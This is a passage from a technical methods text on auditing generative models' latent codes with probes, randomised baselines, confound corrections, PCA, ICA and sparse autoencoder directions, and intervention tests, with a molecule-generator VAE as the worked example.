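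The same number of examples can be enough to detect a property that the code does contain. Fitting $d$ weights to $n$ examples multiplies the prediction error by about $n/(n-d)$, here 1.9. If the property is spread evenly over the 256 dimensions and the ideal probe explains 81% of its variance, the fitted probe would still explain roughly 60% on new examples. A corrected sweep of the individual dimensions, using the same data, would miss almost all of them.

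Rotating the code does not change the ridge probe's score. If $z'=Qz$ for a rotation $Q$, the weights $w'=Qw$ give the same predictions, because $w'^\top z'=w^\top Q^\top Qz=w^\top z$, and the same penalty, because a rotation preserves length. The best probe on the rotated code therefore makes the same predictions as the best probe on the original code. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which a rotation can change. For example, a 45° rotation raises this sum from 1 to 1.41 for the weights (1, 0), so the lasso may choose a different probe. Ridge regression also loses its invariance if every dimension is rescaled to unit variance before fitting, but ordinary least squares does not.

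Reducing the code to its leading principal components before fitting the probe is risky, because a high-variance direction may contain little of interest. In the middle layers of GPT-2, a single direction accounts for about 97% of the variance of the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction explained none of the variation in token frequency, while a regression on the whole residual stream explained 94%.

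### Add a nonlinear probe

The next step is to fit a small neural network (MLP) to the same training examples and compare its held-out score with the linear probe's. If the scores are close, a weighted sum of the dimensions captures nearly all the information the network can use. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) tested linear and nonlinear probes for detecting false answers from language models' hidden states, across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The linear and nonlinear probes never differed by more than 0.01.

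A large gap means that the code contains the property in a form that a weighted sum misses, including cases where every dimension has zero correlation with the property. But the gap can also be large when a linear classifier would make no mistakes. Suppose 1% of molecules have some feature, and they are exactly the ones whose codes lie beyond a threshold along one direction. If positions along that direction are normally distributed, linear regression explains only 7% of the variance in the yes-or-no label. For rare or yes-or-no properties, the auditor should therefore fit a logistic regression before concluding that the code is nonlinear.

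To identify the kind of nonlinearity, one can add the squares and products of the latent dimensions to a linear regression. Squares alone are not enough, because the choice of axes determines whether a quadratic relationship appears as squares or products. For example, the product $z_1z_2$ becomes half the difference of two squares after a 45° rotation. The number of squares and products grows from 55 with ten dimensions to 32,896 with 256, so this only works for small codes or very large samples.

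The nonlinear probe also needs more data than the linear one. If it scores lower, it has probably overfitted. If both probes fail, the code may lack the property or contain it in a form that is hard to learn.

### Probes that memorise

A flexible probe can score well by recognising individual inputs. Control tasks measure how easily it does this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version for language models in which every word type gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe that memorises words will do well on new sentences too. If a probe scores almost as high on the random labels as on the real ones, its score on the real labels is weak evidence that the code represents the property. For molecules, one could give every ring framework a random value and test on new molecules with the same frameworks.

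Shuffling the labels separately for every example does not detect this kind of memorising, because anything the probe memorises from the shuffled labels is useless on new examples. Its score on those examples falls to chance however flexible it is.

Another remedy is to measure description length, as Voita and Titov proposed in 2020. One version imagines sending the labels to someone who already has the codes:

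1. Send a small first batch of labels without any compression.
2. Train the probe on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to compress the next batch. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2p$ bits.
3. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, and add up the bits.

A useless probe needs about 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 balanced yes-or-no labels. A probe that learns the property from a few examples needs far fewer bits than one that reaches the same accuracy only at the end. The total number of bits therefore reflects both how easy the property is to extract and how accurately the probe finally predicts it.

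### Information already in the input

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis, without correction for multiple tests, found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT model with all its weights replaced by random numbers. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the token representations in each sentence. Several principal components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at $p<0.05$ without correction. A simple probe also predicted whether the review was positive better than chance.

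After a correction for multiple tests, the correlations would probably no longer be significant, but the probe would still succeed. Even random weights give every word its own vector, so a sentence's average vector still depends on its words, and a probe can learn which words are favourable.

The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on randomised networks. If $T$ is the score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores on $B$ randomised ones, then

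$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a $p$-value just below 0.05. In a test with 100, probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the randomised networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than those on the randomised networks only at the middle layers.

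A third experiment tested whether a small language model encodes where places are. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised only the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and about 38% was still recoverable after the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clear by the end. So training adds spatial information in these layers, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

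Other baselines break something different. The first two in the table test whether the association is real, and the rest help explain it.

| Baseline | What changes | What it means if the real score is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The link between each code and its property value | There is no evidence that the code contains the property |
| Control task | Random labels that stay the same for each type of input | The probe may be memorising inputs |
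| Randomised network | Everything learned in training | Training may not have made the property easier to read |
| Randomised later layers | What those layers learned | The earlier layers or the input may already supply the property |
| Rotated code | The axes | For a ridge probe this is always so; for single dimensions, the axes are not special |

In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes on a trained language model had a median accuracy of about 0.998. The median was 0.50 with shuffled labels, but on an untrained network it was 0.65 for the residual stream and 0.80 for the hidden units. An auditor who used only shuffled labels as the baseline would have overestimated how much of the accuracy came from training.

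If a trained VAE encoder only ties with a randomised one, the property may still be present in its code, because a randomised encoder may preserve the property too. Anyone with access to the codes could then still extract it. This baseline works only for encoded data. When codes are drawn from the prior, randomising the decoder would change the outputs, and so the property itself.

### Confounding

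A probe can also detect a confound that merely accompanies the property. The common remedies are to subtract from the property whatever the confound predicts, to remove the confound from the code, and to compare only examples in which the confound is the same.

Steier (2026) used the last two in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*. The study examined ten networks that predict properties of small molecules, to see whether their codes describe the arrangement of the atoms in addition to the molecule's composition (its elements and number of atoms). One target was the HOMO–LUMO gap, an energy difference between electron orbitals. For the best network, PaiNN, a linear probe explained 95% of the variance in this gap. Composition alone explained 39%. After a linear regression had removed composition from the code, the probe still explained 53%.

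The regression must be fitted only on the training examples, or information about the test examples leaks into the correction. Like linear concept erasure, it also leaves nonlinear traces behind. Steier showed this with average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. After the removal, ridge regression correctly scored about zero, but boosted decision trees still explained between 68% and 95% of the variance. Steier calls these scores inflated and recommends linear probes. But the codes did still contain information about composition, so the scores would be misleading only as a measure of how well the codes describe the arrangement of the atoms.

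Comparing matched examples avoids this problem. Steier took pairs of molecules with the same formula but different structures, so composition could not help predict which had the larger gap. A linear classifier given the difference between their PaiNN codes picked the correct molecule 94.6% of the time. This figure may be somewhat too high, since the cross-validation seems to have split the data by pair rather than by molecule, which would let the same molecule appear in both training and test pairs.

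### Chemical properties in a transformer VAE

Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026), in *Molecules Meet Language*, applied most of these checks to a molecule generator. They trained transformer-based VAEs on 794,403 molecules written in SELFIES, a text notation designed so that any string decodes to a valid molecule. Training used no chemical properties. They then froze the models, encoded the molecules and fitted linear probes to 15 properties that software can compute from a molecule's structure.

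The string is an obvious confound, since larger molecules need longer strings. Elabid and colleagues measured four features of each string: its length, its number of branch tokens, its number of ring tokens, and the entropy of its tokens (roughly, how varied they are). They predicted each property from these features with ridge regression, subtracted the prediction, and fitted new probes to the remainder. The table gives the held-out $R^2$ before and after this correction for their main model, which has 256 latent dimensions and generates the string one token at a time.

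| Property | Linear, before | Linear, after | MLP, before | MLP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms other than hydrogen | 0.975 | 0.655 | 0.996 | 0.933 |
| Molecular weight | 0.948 | 0.592 | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Structural complexity | 0.951 | 0.701 | 0.986 | 0.917 |
| Rings | 0.938 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.958 |
| Aromatic rings | 0.894 | 0.756 | 0.955 | 0.902 |
| logP | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.901 |
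| Polar surface area | 0.806 | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.916 |
| Hydrogen-bond acceptors | 0.801 | 0.676 | 0.926 | 0.884 |
| Share of saturated carbons | 0.895 | 0.831 | 0.982 | 0.966 |
| Hydrogen-bond donors | 0.500 | 0.462 | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| Atoms joining two rings at a single point | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.628 | 0.608 |
| Bridgehead atoms | 0.152 | 0.121 | 0.785 | 0.771 |
| Drug-likeness | 0.462 | 0.391 | 0.803 | 0.771 |
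| Rotatable bonds | 0.691 | 0.475 | 0.909 | 0.849 |
| Ease of synthesis | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.814 | 0.795 |
| Average | 0.703 | 0.567 | 0.895 | 0.859 |

The corrected scores are shares of the variance that the string features leave unexplained. For logP, the string features explain 36% of the variance, and the code explains 69% of the remaining 64%, or 44% of the total. The two parts add up to almost exactly the uncorrected score of 80%. So string features could account for a little under half of the linear probe's success with logP, but not the rest, at least not through a linear relationship.

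Correcting for string length removes nearly all the variance in the number of atoms. The two have a rank correlation of 0.976, so if their relationship is close to linear, at most about 5% of the variance remains. The drop from 0.975 to 0.655 is not evidence that the model fails to encode size, since a molecule's size is the main reason its string is long.

The MLP's corrected scores need more caution because the correction was linear. It would not fully remove a curved relationship between string length and a property, so the MLP could still predict part of the property from length. Fitting a flexible model to the four string features, or comparing only molecules with strings of the same length, would give a stricter test.

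The gap between the probes is largest for the two rare kinds of ring atom. Elabid and colleagues conclude that the code represents these properties in nonlinear combinations of its dimensions, without a stable direction for each. That may be right, but a single direction with a threshold would produce a similar gap for such rare features. Logistic regression could distinguish the two explanations.

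The basic controls worked. Scores fell to about zero with shuffled labels, and the directions that the probes found hardly changed across 100 resamples of the training data. However, ridge regression scored 0.034 higher on average than ordinary least squares before the correction and 0.061 higher after it. With 256 dimensions and some 635,000 training molecules, ridge regression's penalty should make almost no difference. The two probes may have used different samples or settings, so small differences between scores in this study mean little.

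A model can reconstruct strings accurately without having a code that is easy to read. A second model, which writes all the tokens at once, reproduced 99.8% of strings exactly, compared with 97.8% for the main model, but its average linear score was lower, at 0.596 before the correction and 0.381 after it.

The researchers then tested whether moving along these directions changed the molecules' properties. They encoded 50 molecules, moved each code along the direction given by a property's uncorrected linear probe, decoded 100 points along the way and recomputed the property. The median value rose steadily for six properties: logP, polar surface area, hydrogen-bond acceptors, the share of saturated carbons, the number of atoms and structural complexity. The ring counts changed less regularly, and ease of synthesis was unstable.

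These results are encouraging for a model that never saw a property label during training, but the steps were very large, extending to 150 units each way, whereas a code drawn from the 256-dimensional prior has a length of about 16. The weight β on the KL term was low, so the encoded molecules may have spread out more than the prior, but the far ends of these paths may still lie well outside the region of real molecules. The directions were also uncorrected, so polar surface area may have risen partly because the molecules got larger.

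### Single features and the whole activation

Comparisons in language models show how much a search for single features can miss. These comparisons often use sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature will be interpretable.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried to predict when GPT-2 small would fail a simple task. Each of 300 prompts named two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model had to name the recipient. It failed 61 times. The best of 24,576 features predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.839. The best 100 features together reached 0.927, and a logistic regression on the whole 768-dimensional residual stream reached 0.929. The 100-feature score may be slightly too high, because they apparently ranked the features on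 all the prompts, including those used for testing.

Confounding explains much of this. The best feature was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. Knowing only whether a prompt mentions keys gives an AUROC of 0.84, so the best feature was no more informative than that one word.

The pattern is similar elsewhere. For Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan report an average accuracy of about 58% with one feature, 79% with 20, 83% with 100 and 86% with a probe on the whole activation. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on selected features with logistic regression on the whole activation, using 113 classification tasks and Gemma-2-9B. Logistic regression did better on average, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple probes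 on the whole activation also detected concepts in text significantly better than single features did.

A search for single features can find nothing even when the property is easy to recover. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes such a case in a physics model with 256-dimensional codes. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single feature passed the study's validation tests for this property.

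Sparse features still have advantages. In Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, a few features responded to specific chemical groups much more selectively than any unit of the original activations. People can inspect and name such features more easily than a weighted sum of hundreds of dimensions.

Some properties can be predicted from only a few units. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that about ten selected neurons were enough to predict well whether a sentence is grammatical. Random sets of the same size also beat a trivial guess, which suggests that many neurons contain overlapping information about grammar. A probe on the whole code cannot distinguish a property encoded this redundantly from one that requires hundreds of dimensions. To distinguish them, the auditor can select the best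 1, 10 and 100 dimensions on the training data and plot the held-out score against the number of dimensions.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

The main objection to probes is that a model may not use the information they recover. This does not matter for some audits, such as when the concern is that someone could extract a person's gender from the codes. But being able to predict a property from the codes does not mean that changing them would control it.

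In one of Elabid and colleagues' other two models, a linear probe explained 76% of the variance in the number of hydrogen-bond acceptors. Moving the code along the probe's direction raised the number of acceptors at first, then lowered it. In the other model, the decoded molecules often stayed the same over long stretches and then changed abruptly. The code as a whole must still control these properties, because the decoder has no other input, but moving along the probe's direction did not control them reliably.

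Another test is to delete the direction that a linear probe has identified and measure how much the model's performance changes, as Elazar and colleagues did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi did something similar by removing their best feature. Accuracy on the prompts about keys fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature was not by itself the cause of the failures. This is only weak evidence that the model ignores the information, because the researchers left in place at least nine other features that distinguished failures from successes almost as well.

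## Finding a direction that works and testing it by intervention

If a probe predicts a property from the whole code but no single latent dimension does, the property may lie along a direction between the axes. The auditor can use that direction without retraining the model by writing each code in a new basis, $z'=Qz$, and undoing the change before decoding. Choosing $Q$ is difficult. Methods that use only the codes can reveal how training organised them, while methods that use labels are more likely to find a direction for the property, but also more likely to find one by chance. With either kind of method, the auditor has to move the code along the direction and decode it to learn whether the direction controls the property.

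### Principal components

PCA subtracts the mean code, computes the covariance matrix and takes its eigenvectors, starting with the direction of greatest variance. It can find the direction for a property if the property accounts for much of the variance and everything else varies at right angles to it, by different amounts. PCA can't pick out a useful direction in the input noise of a GAN, because the noise has the same variance in every direction.

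*GANSpace* (Härkönen et al., 2020) therefore applied PCA further inside the generator. For StyleGAN, it used the principal components of $w$, the intermediate code that StyleGAN computes from the input noise. BigGAN has no such code, so *GANSpace* ran PCA on the output of the first linear layer, then used regression to find the matching directions in the input noise. In all the models it studied, only the first 20 or so components changed the viewpoint or layout. In a StyleGAN2 model of cats, randomising the first 8 of 512 principal-component coordinates changed the pose but largely preserved the colouring, whereas randomising 8 arbitrary directions changed almost nothing. A single component could still mix properties, as in a face model where one component changed both head rotation and apparent gender, though applying it only to the first three layers gave a purer rotation.

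Principal components also seem to work for turbine blades. In *BladeSDF*, Nair, Ravi and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder that takes a 256-dimensional code and a point in space and returns the point's distance from the blade's surface. There is no encoder, so training adjusts the codes together with the decoder, and encoding a new blade means optimising its code with the decoder fixed. The researchers trained on 222 synthetic designs and ran PCA on the codes of 300 others. Along the first component, a taper ratio called $K_1$ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, and along the second, the ratio of the top chord length to the bottom one, $K_3$, fell from 0.8 to 0.2.

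The evidence for each component is that three blades fall in the expected order, with no correlation coefficient. An unrelated parameter would rise or fall steadily across three randomly chosen blades a third of the time, and any of the ten parameters could do so by chance. The list of parameters defines $K_1$ as the ratio of the large diameters, but the analysis describes it as the ratio of the small diameters, so it is unclear which ratio the first component follows. The blades were existing designs with their own codes, so the comparison shows an association, not the effect of moving a code along the component. Correlating the leading components with all ten parameters across the 300 blades would be easy and a much better test.

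### Independent components

ICA recovers linearly mixed factors if they are independent and non-Gaussian. It first whitens the code by rescaling its principal components to equal variance, so that only a rotation remains to be found. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023) replaced PCA with ICA in the GANSpace method in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, and the edits improved in quality and mixed fewer properties. ICA is less promising for a VAE whose codes closely follow a Gaussian prior, because it requires non-Gaussian factors.

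Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two questions that are easy to confuse. A model is *statistically* identifiable if all optimal training runs give the same codes, up to a stated kind of transformation such as a rotation. It is *structurally* identifiable if those codes also match the real factors behind the data. For two optimal encoders $f$ and $f'$ and real factors $u$, the approximate versions are

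$$\|f-h\circ f'\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{(statistical)},\qquad \|h\circ f-u\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{(structural)}$$

where $h$ is one of the allowed transformations.

Their first theorem concerns models whose outputs are the same in every optimal run, such as autoencoders that all learn the best reconstruction. If the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, the codes from different runs agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$. The error is zero if the decoder preserves distances exactly. The second theorem shows that whitening and ICA can then remove the rotation, leaving only the order and signs of the coordinates undetermined, again with some error.

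For the latent dimensions to match the real factors, the factors must also be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly, and the process that produces the data must nearly preserve distances. A white square that slides sideways meets the last condition, since each small step changes the same number of pixels. If the square's size varies too, as in dSprites, the condition holds only approximately. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance conditions are hard to test.

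In pairs of trained models, ICA removed only part of the rotation. The researchers measured the mismatch between two runs after the best reordering and sign changes. They then compared the improvement from ICA with the improvement from the best rotation, which can be found only by using both codes. ICA achieved 59% of the best rotation's improvement for a pair of masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, but only 25% for two copies of the language model Pythia-160M.

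They then applied ICA to plain autoencoders. The table gives modularity, which is high when each latent dimension encodes only one factor. The scores for the two VAEs come from earlier work by Hsu and colleagues.

| Images | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with ICA | β-VAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
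| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The improvement is large and impressive for a step that takes no retraining, but it did not extend to the only real photographs. The researchers also used labels to choose the training settings, so an auditor without labels should expect a smaller improvement. An autoencoder with discrete codes scored even higher on some datasets, reaching 0.95 on Shapes3D and 0.61 on MPI3D.

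Compactness matters more than modularity to someone looking for a single property, because compactness is high when only one dimension encodes each factor. ICA raised average compactness from 0.25 to 0.40, but the β-VAE scored 0.55 and the β-TCVAE 0.59. An independent component may therefore respond to only one factor while several other components respond to the same factor.

The last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. Biologists want to know whether switching off a gene changes the cells, but the images also differ between plates (the trays that hold the cells) for technical reasons. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish treated from untreated cells and tested them on held-out plates. They used decision trees, which split on one dimension at a time, so rotating the code can change the result. The AUROC below is an average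 over six genes. Concentration is the percentage by which the AUROC from the most-used quarter of the dimensions exceeds the AUROC from the rest.

| Code | AUROC | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 16% |
| Whitened | 0.72 | 33% |
| Whitened, then ICA | 0.73 | 39% |
| Whitened, then a random rotation | 0.70 | 29% |

ICA beat the random rotation for all six genes, which is good evidence that its axes are better than arbitrary ones. However, most of the rise in concentration remained after a random rotation, so it came from whitening. The researchers conclude that ICA separates biological from technical variation. That would explain the better results on new plates, but they did not directly test which components contained the differences between plates.

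### Directions from labels

If labels are available, the most obvious direction to try is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe. Another is the vector of covariances between the latent dimensions and the property, which for a yes-or-no property is parallel to the difference between the two groups' mean codes. The two directions coincide if the dimensions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In the earlier example of suppression, $y=z_1-2z_2$ with a correlation of 0.5 between the dimensions, the weights are $(1,-2)$ but the covariances are $(0,-1.5)$, so the covariance direction has no $z_1$ component. Moving along $w$ raises the probe's prediction most for a given distance. The covariance direction follows how real codes change with the property, so moving along it also changes whatever usually accompanies the property.

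A few labels can be enough if the code is small. For $d$ uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance and $n$ labelled examples, the cosine between the estimated covariance direction and the true one is roughly

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+d/n}}$$

where $R$ is the multiple correlation of the property with the code. With $R=0.9$ and 256 dimensions, 100 labels give a cosine of about 0.49 and 1,000 labels give 0.87. If the auditor can first reduce the code to ten dimensions that still contain the property, 100 labels give 0.94.

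For GANs, an image classifier can supply the labels. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, proceeded as follows:

1. Generate 500,000 faces from random codes and score each one for an attribute, such as age, with a trained classifier.
2. Keep the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest.
3. Train a linear classifier on the codes of 70% of these faces. The direction $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to its boundary.
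4. Edit a face by decoding $z+\alpha n$ for a chosen step $\alpha$.

The method assumes that a flat boundary separates the two groups. For five attributes, the linear classifiers were right for 96–100% of the held-out extreme faces, but for only 75–90% of all faces. The second range better indicates how well the direction describes an ordinary face. The researchers also labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, found the direction that separated them from the rest, and used it to repair some of the faults.

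Other researchers have used the same kind of direction for molecules. In *Navigating Chemical Space with Latent Flows*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) consider a flat boundary too strong an assumption for molecules. They train a network to recompute the direction at each step, so that the path can curve.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder provides a longer list of candidate directions, one for each feature. Training minimises reconstruction error while limiting how many features are active at once, so the method assumes that the code is a sum of a few features. This assumption is plausible for transformer activations in superposition, but less so for a small VAE in which every active dimension varies with every example. The features do not reproduce the code exactly, so adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the original code is a safer intervention than decoding the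 reconstruction.

The features a sparse autoencoder learns depend heavily on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. By this measure, two autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. Among nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run, and some of these were easy to interpret.

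In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, tended to respond to superficial patterns such as word fragments, and contributed little to reconstruction. More training only reduced their share to about 8%. An older type of sparse autoencoder had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

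Together, the unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run, so they were not simply noise. An experiment with artificial data suggests why. When 20 of 100 features lay in a single plane, autoencoders recovered the plane, but each feature learned there had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Features outside the plane almost always reappeared. If a property matches an unstable feature, the auditor should also test the subspace around it. Stability is also a useful control. It collapsed when the researchers used a randomly initialised GPT-2, even though automatic descriptions of features learned from that model could still score well.

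### The intervention test

To test whether a direction controls the property:

1. Fix the direction, its sign and the step sizes before looking at any test outputs. Steps of one and two standard deviations of the codes along the direction, both ways, are a sensible choice.
2. Draw new starting codes that played no part in finding the direction.
3. Decode each code before and after every step. If the decoder is random, use the same random numbers both times.
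4. Measure the target, a list of other properties, and whether the output is valid.
5. Repeat with at least 199 random directions of equal length, using the same starting codes, and count how many change the target as much.

Wei and colleagues used a random unit-length direction and a random single axis as baselines. The single-axis baseline is useful here because it also shows what the auditor gains by using a direction that isn't one of the original axes.

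A direction that works must beat random directions, but this is easy in a large code. If the property changes linearly, the effect of a step is proportional to the cosine between the step and the best direction. With 256 dimensions, the cosines for random directions have a standard deviation of 1/16. A direction with a cosine of 0.125 would beat about 95% of random ones while producing only an eighth of the possible effect. The auditor should also report the size of the effect, preferably as a share of the best known direction's effect.

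Comparing steps of equal length can also be unfair if the codes vary much more in some directions than in others. A one-unit step may be ordinary along the first principal component but land far outside the data along the last. Drawing the random directions from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the codes, and measuring each step in standard deviations along its direction, makes the comparison fairer.

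### Leaving the data region

A decoder can behave strangely on codes unlike those it saw in training. Shen and colleagues found that faces stopped looking like the same person once the code was more than about 5 units from the boundary. Fewer than one in a million random codes lie that far out. To detect this problem, it is better to check the code's position along the direction than its length, because a typical code with 512 dimensions has a length of 22.6, and a step of 5 at right angles to it raises this only to 23.2.

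Even replacing a coordinate with its value from another real code can produce a code outside the data region. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the codes fill a disc of radius $r$, combining the horizontal coordinate of the rightmost point with the vertical coordinate of the topmost point gives a code at distance $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. Some codes outside the region are harmless because later layers ignore the part that changed. Others produce the expected output through a mechanism that the model does not normally use.

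Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how easily a search finds such mechanisms. They gave language models hidden pathways that no benchmark prompt activated, so the models' answers on those prompts stayed the same. They then optimised a direction so that changing the code along it would switch the model's answer between "he" and "she". When the pathways involved individual units leaving their normal range, 81–100% of the successful interventions relied mainly on one of these pathways. The distance from the nearest normal code was worse than chance at distinguishing these successes from genuine ones.

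The experiment shows that an optimised search can exploit such pathways, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in natural models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed the detectable warning sign, though the method can miss pathways whose units stay within their normal range. The mechanism may not matter to an auditor who only wants to control the output. An auditor who claims that the model normally encodes the property along this direction should also check that small steps have an effect and that the direction agrees with how the property varies among unaltered codes.

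### Correlated properties and filters

Directions for correlated properties tend to overlap. If the code follows a standard Gaussian and two properties are linear in it, their correlation equals the cosine between their directions. Shen and colleagues found a cosine of 0.49 between the age and gender directions in a face model, close to the 0.42 correlation between the two scores in the generated faces. In the molecule VAE of Elabid and colleagues, the angles between probe directions also largely reflected the correlations between properties.

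To change age without gender, Shen and colleagues subtracted the overlap:

$$n_{\text{new}}=n_{\text{age}}-(n_{\text{age}}^\top n_{\text{gender}})\,n_{\text{gender}}$$

If both properties are linear and the cosine is 0.49, a step of the same length in the new direction still has 87% of the effect on age. This method worked well on the input noise but not always on StyleGAN's second code, where moving along the age direction also added glasses, even though that direction was almost perpendicular to the one for glasses. Perpendicular directions can therefore still have side effects, so the auditor has to measure the other properties in the decoded outputs.

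Some side effects come from the training data. Härkönen and colleagues found that making a car sportier also moved it to an open road, probably because advertisers photograph such cars there. Some combinations of attributes seemed unavailable. For example, a direction that added wrinkles to adult faces had no significant effect on a child's face. Averaging over all starting codes would hide such differences, so the auditor should also look at the spread of effects.

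Filters after the decoder can also distort the result. Suppose a property is standard normal across molecules, a step raises it by 0.5 in every molecule, and a filter discards molecules with values above 1. The average of the remaining molecules rises by only 0.28, because the filter now discards 31% of them instead of 16%. Comparing each molecule with its own starting point, using only pairs in which both pass the filter, gives the correct 0.5. This correction is exact only because the step affects every molecule equally. If effects differ, the surviving pairs may be unrepresentative, so it is best to measure the property before filtering.

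### Would a search always find something?

With enough freedom, a search would find a direction that appears to work even for an unrelated property, just as a probe without a penalty can explain much of the variance of such a property in its own training examples. Choosing from a fixed list is less risky, but with 669 examples, the best of 16,384 independent, unrelated features would still have a correlation of about 0.16 with the property. Nonlinear maps give even more freedom. Liu and Chen cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that sufficiently flexible maps can align any network with any algorithm.

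Held-out data remove most of this problem. A direction that fits only by chance has an expected correlation of zero on new examples, however long the search took. The auditor should use one set of examples to fit directions, a second to choose among them, and a third only once, for the final test. This separation also matters for unsupervised methods if the auditor uses labels to choose which component to keep. For example, Wei and colleagues trained several unsupervised paths and chose the one along which the property correlated most strongly with the step number. That correlation probably overestimates the correlation for new molecules, because they used it to choose the path.

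A direction can work consistently on held-out data and still rely on an unusual mechanism. When Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that the model normally used, the search still found interventions that succeeded on new examples, mostly through the planted pathways. The checks on step size and side effects are therefore still needed.

The result is easier to judge if the auditor limits the number of candidate directions before starting. The limit might be 20 principal components, 20 independent components and one probe direction. If all 41 go to the final test, a Bonferroni correction would require a $p$-value below about 0.0012 for each. Repeating the entire search with shuffled labels shows how good a direction it finds by chance. The auditor should count abandoned methods and settings toward the limit.

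A claim about one trained generator only requires repeating the search with new seeds and new samples of examples. A claim about an architecture or training method also requires several generators trained from different seeds. Their codes may be rotated relative to one another, so comparing the direction vectors directly would be misleading. Instead, the auditor can run the same search on each generator and compare how the directions it finds affect held-out codes. If the generators have encoders, the auditor can also encode the same inputs with each, fit a rotation between the codes using half of the inputs, and test on the other half whether the rotated direction still predicts the property.

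## Reading a null result: the audit of a molecule generator

Many published audits never search for a direction or test one on new codes. Naqvi and Peng tested one latent dimension of MolPAQ, their molecule generator, and found no significant correlation with three chemical properties. They concluded that the model distributes chemical information over many dimensions. Their data rule out a steady rise or fall in any of the three properties along this dimension. But several other explanations predict the same result, and some fit the rest of the paper better.

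### How MolPAQ builds a molecule

MolPAQ works in stages, and more than one set of numbers could be called its latent code:

1. A β-VAE encodes molecules from QM9, a database of about 134,000 small molecules. During training, an extra network predicts drug-likeness (QED), synthetic accessibility (SA) and logP from the code.
2. Naqvi and Peng correlate every latent dimension with these properties and keep the dimensions with the strongest correlations.
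3. A network called the conditioner learns to predict the kept dimensions from a list of desired properties.
4. A quantum circuit turns the kept dimensions into a patch, a table of 48 rows in which each row describes a possible atom.
5. An assembly step connects similar rows with bonds, protects six-membered rings, removes surplus bonds and makes some of the others double. It then chooses between two candidate molecules, as described earlier.

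QED is the geometric mean of several desirability scores, each for one feature of the molecule, such as its weight. *Estimation of synthetic accessibility score of drug-like molecules based on molecular complexity* (Ertl and Schuffenhauer, 2009) introduced SA, which runs from 1 (easy to make) to 10 (very difficult).

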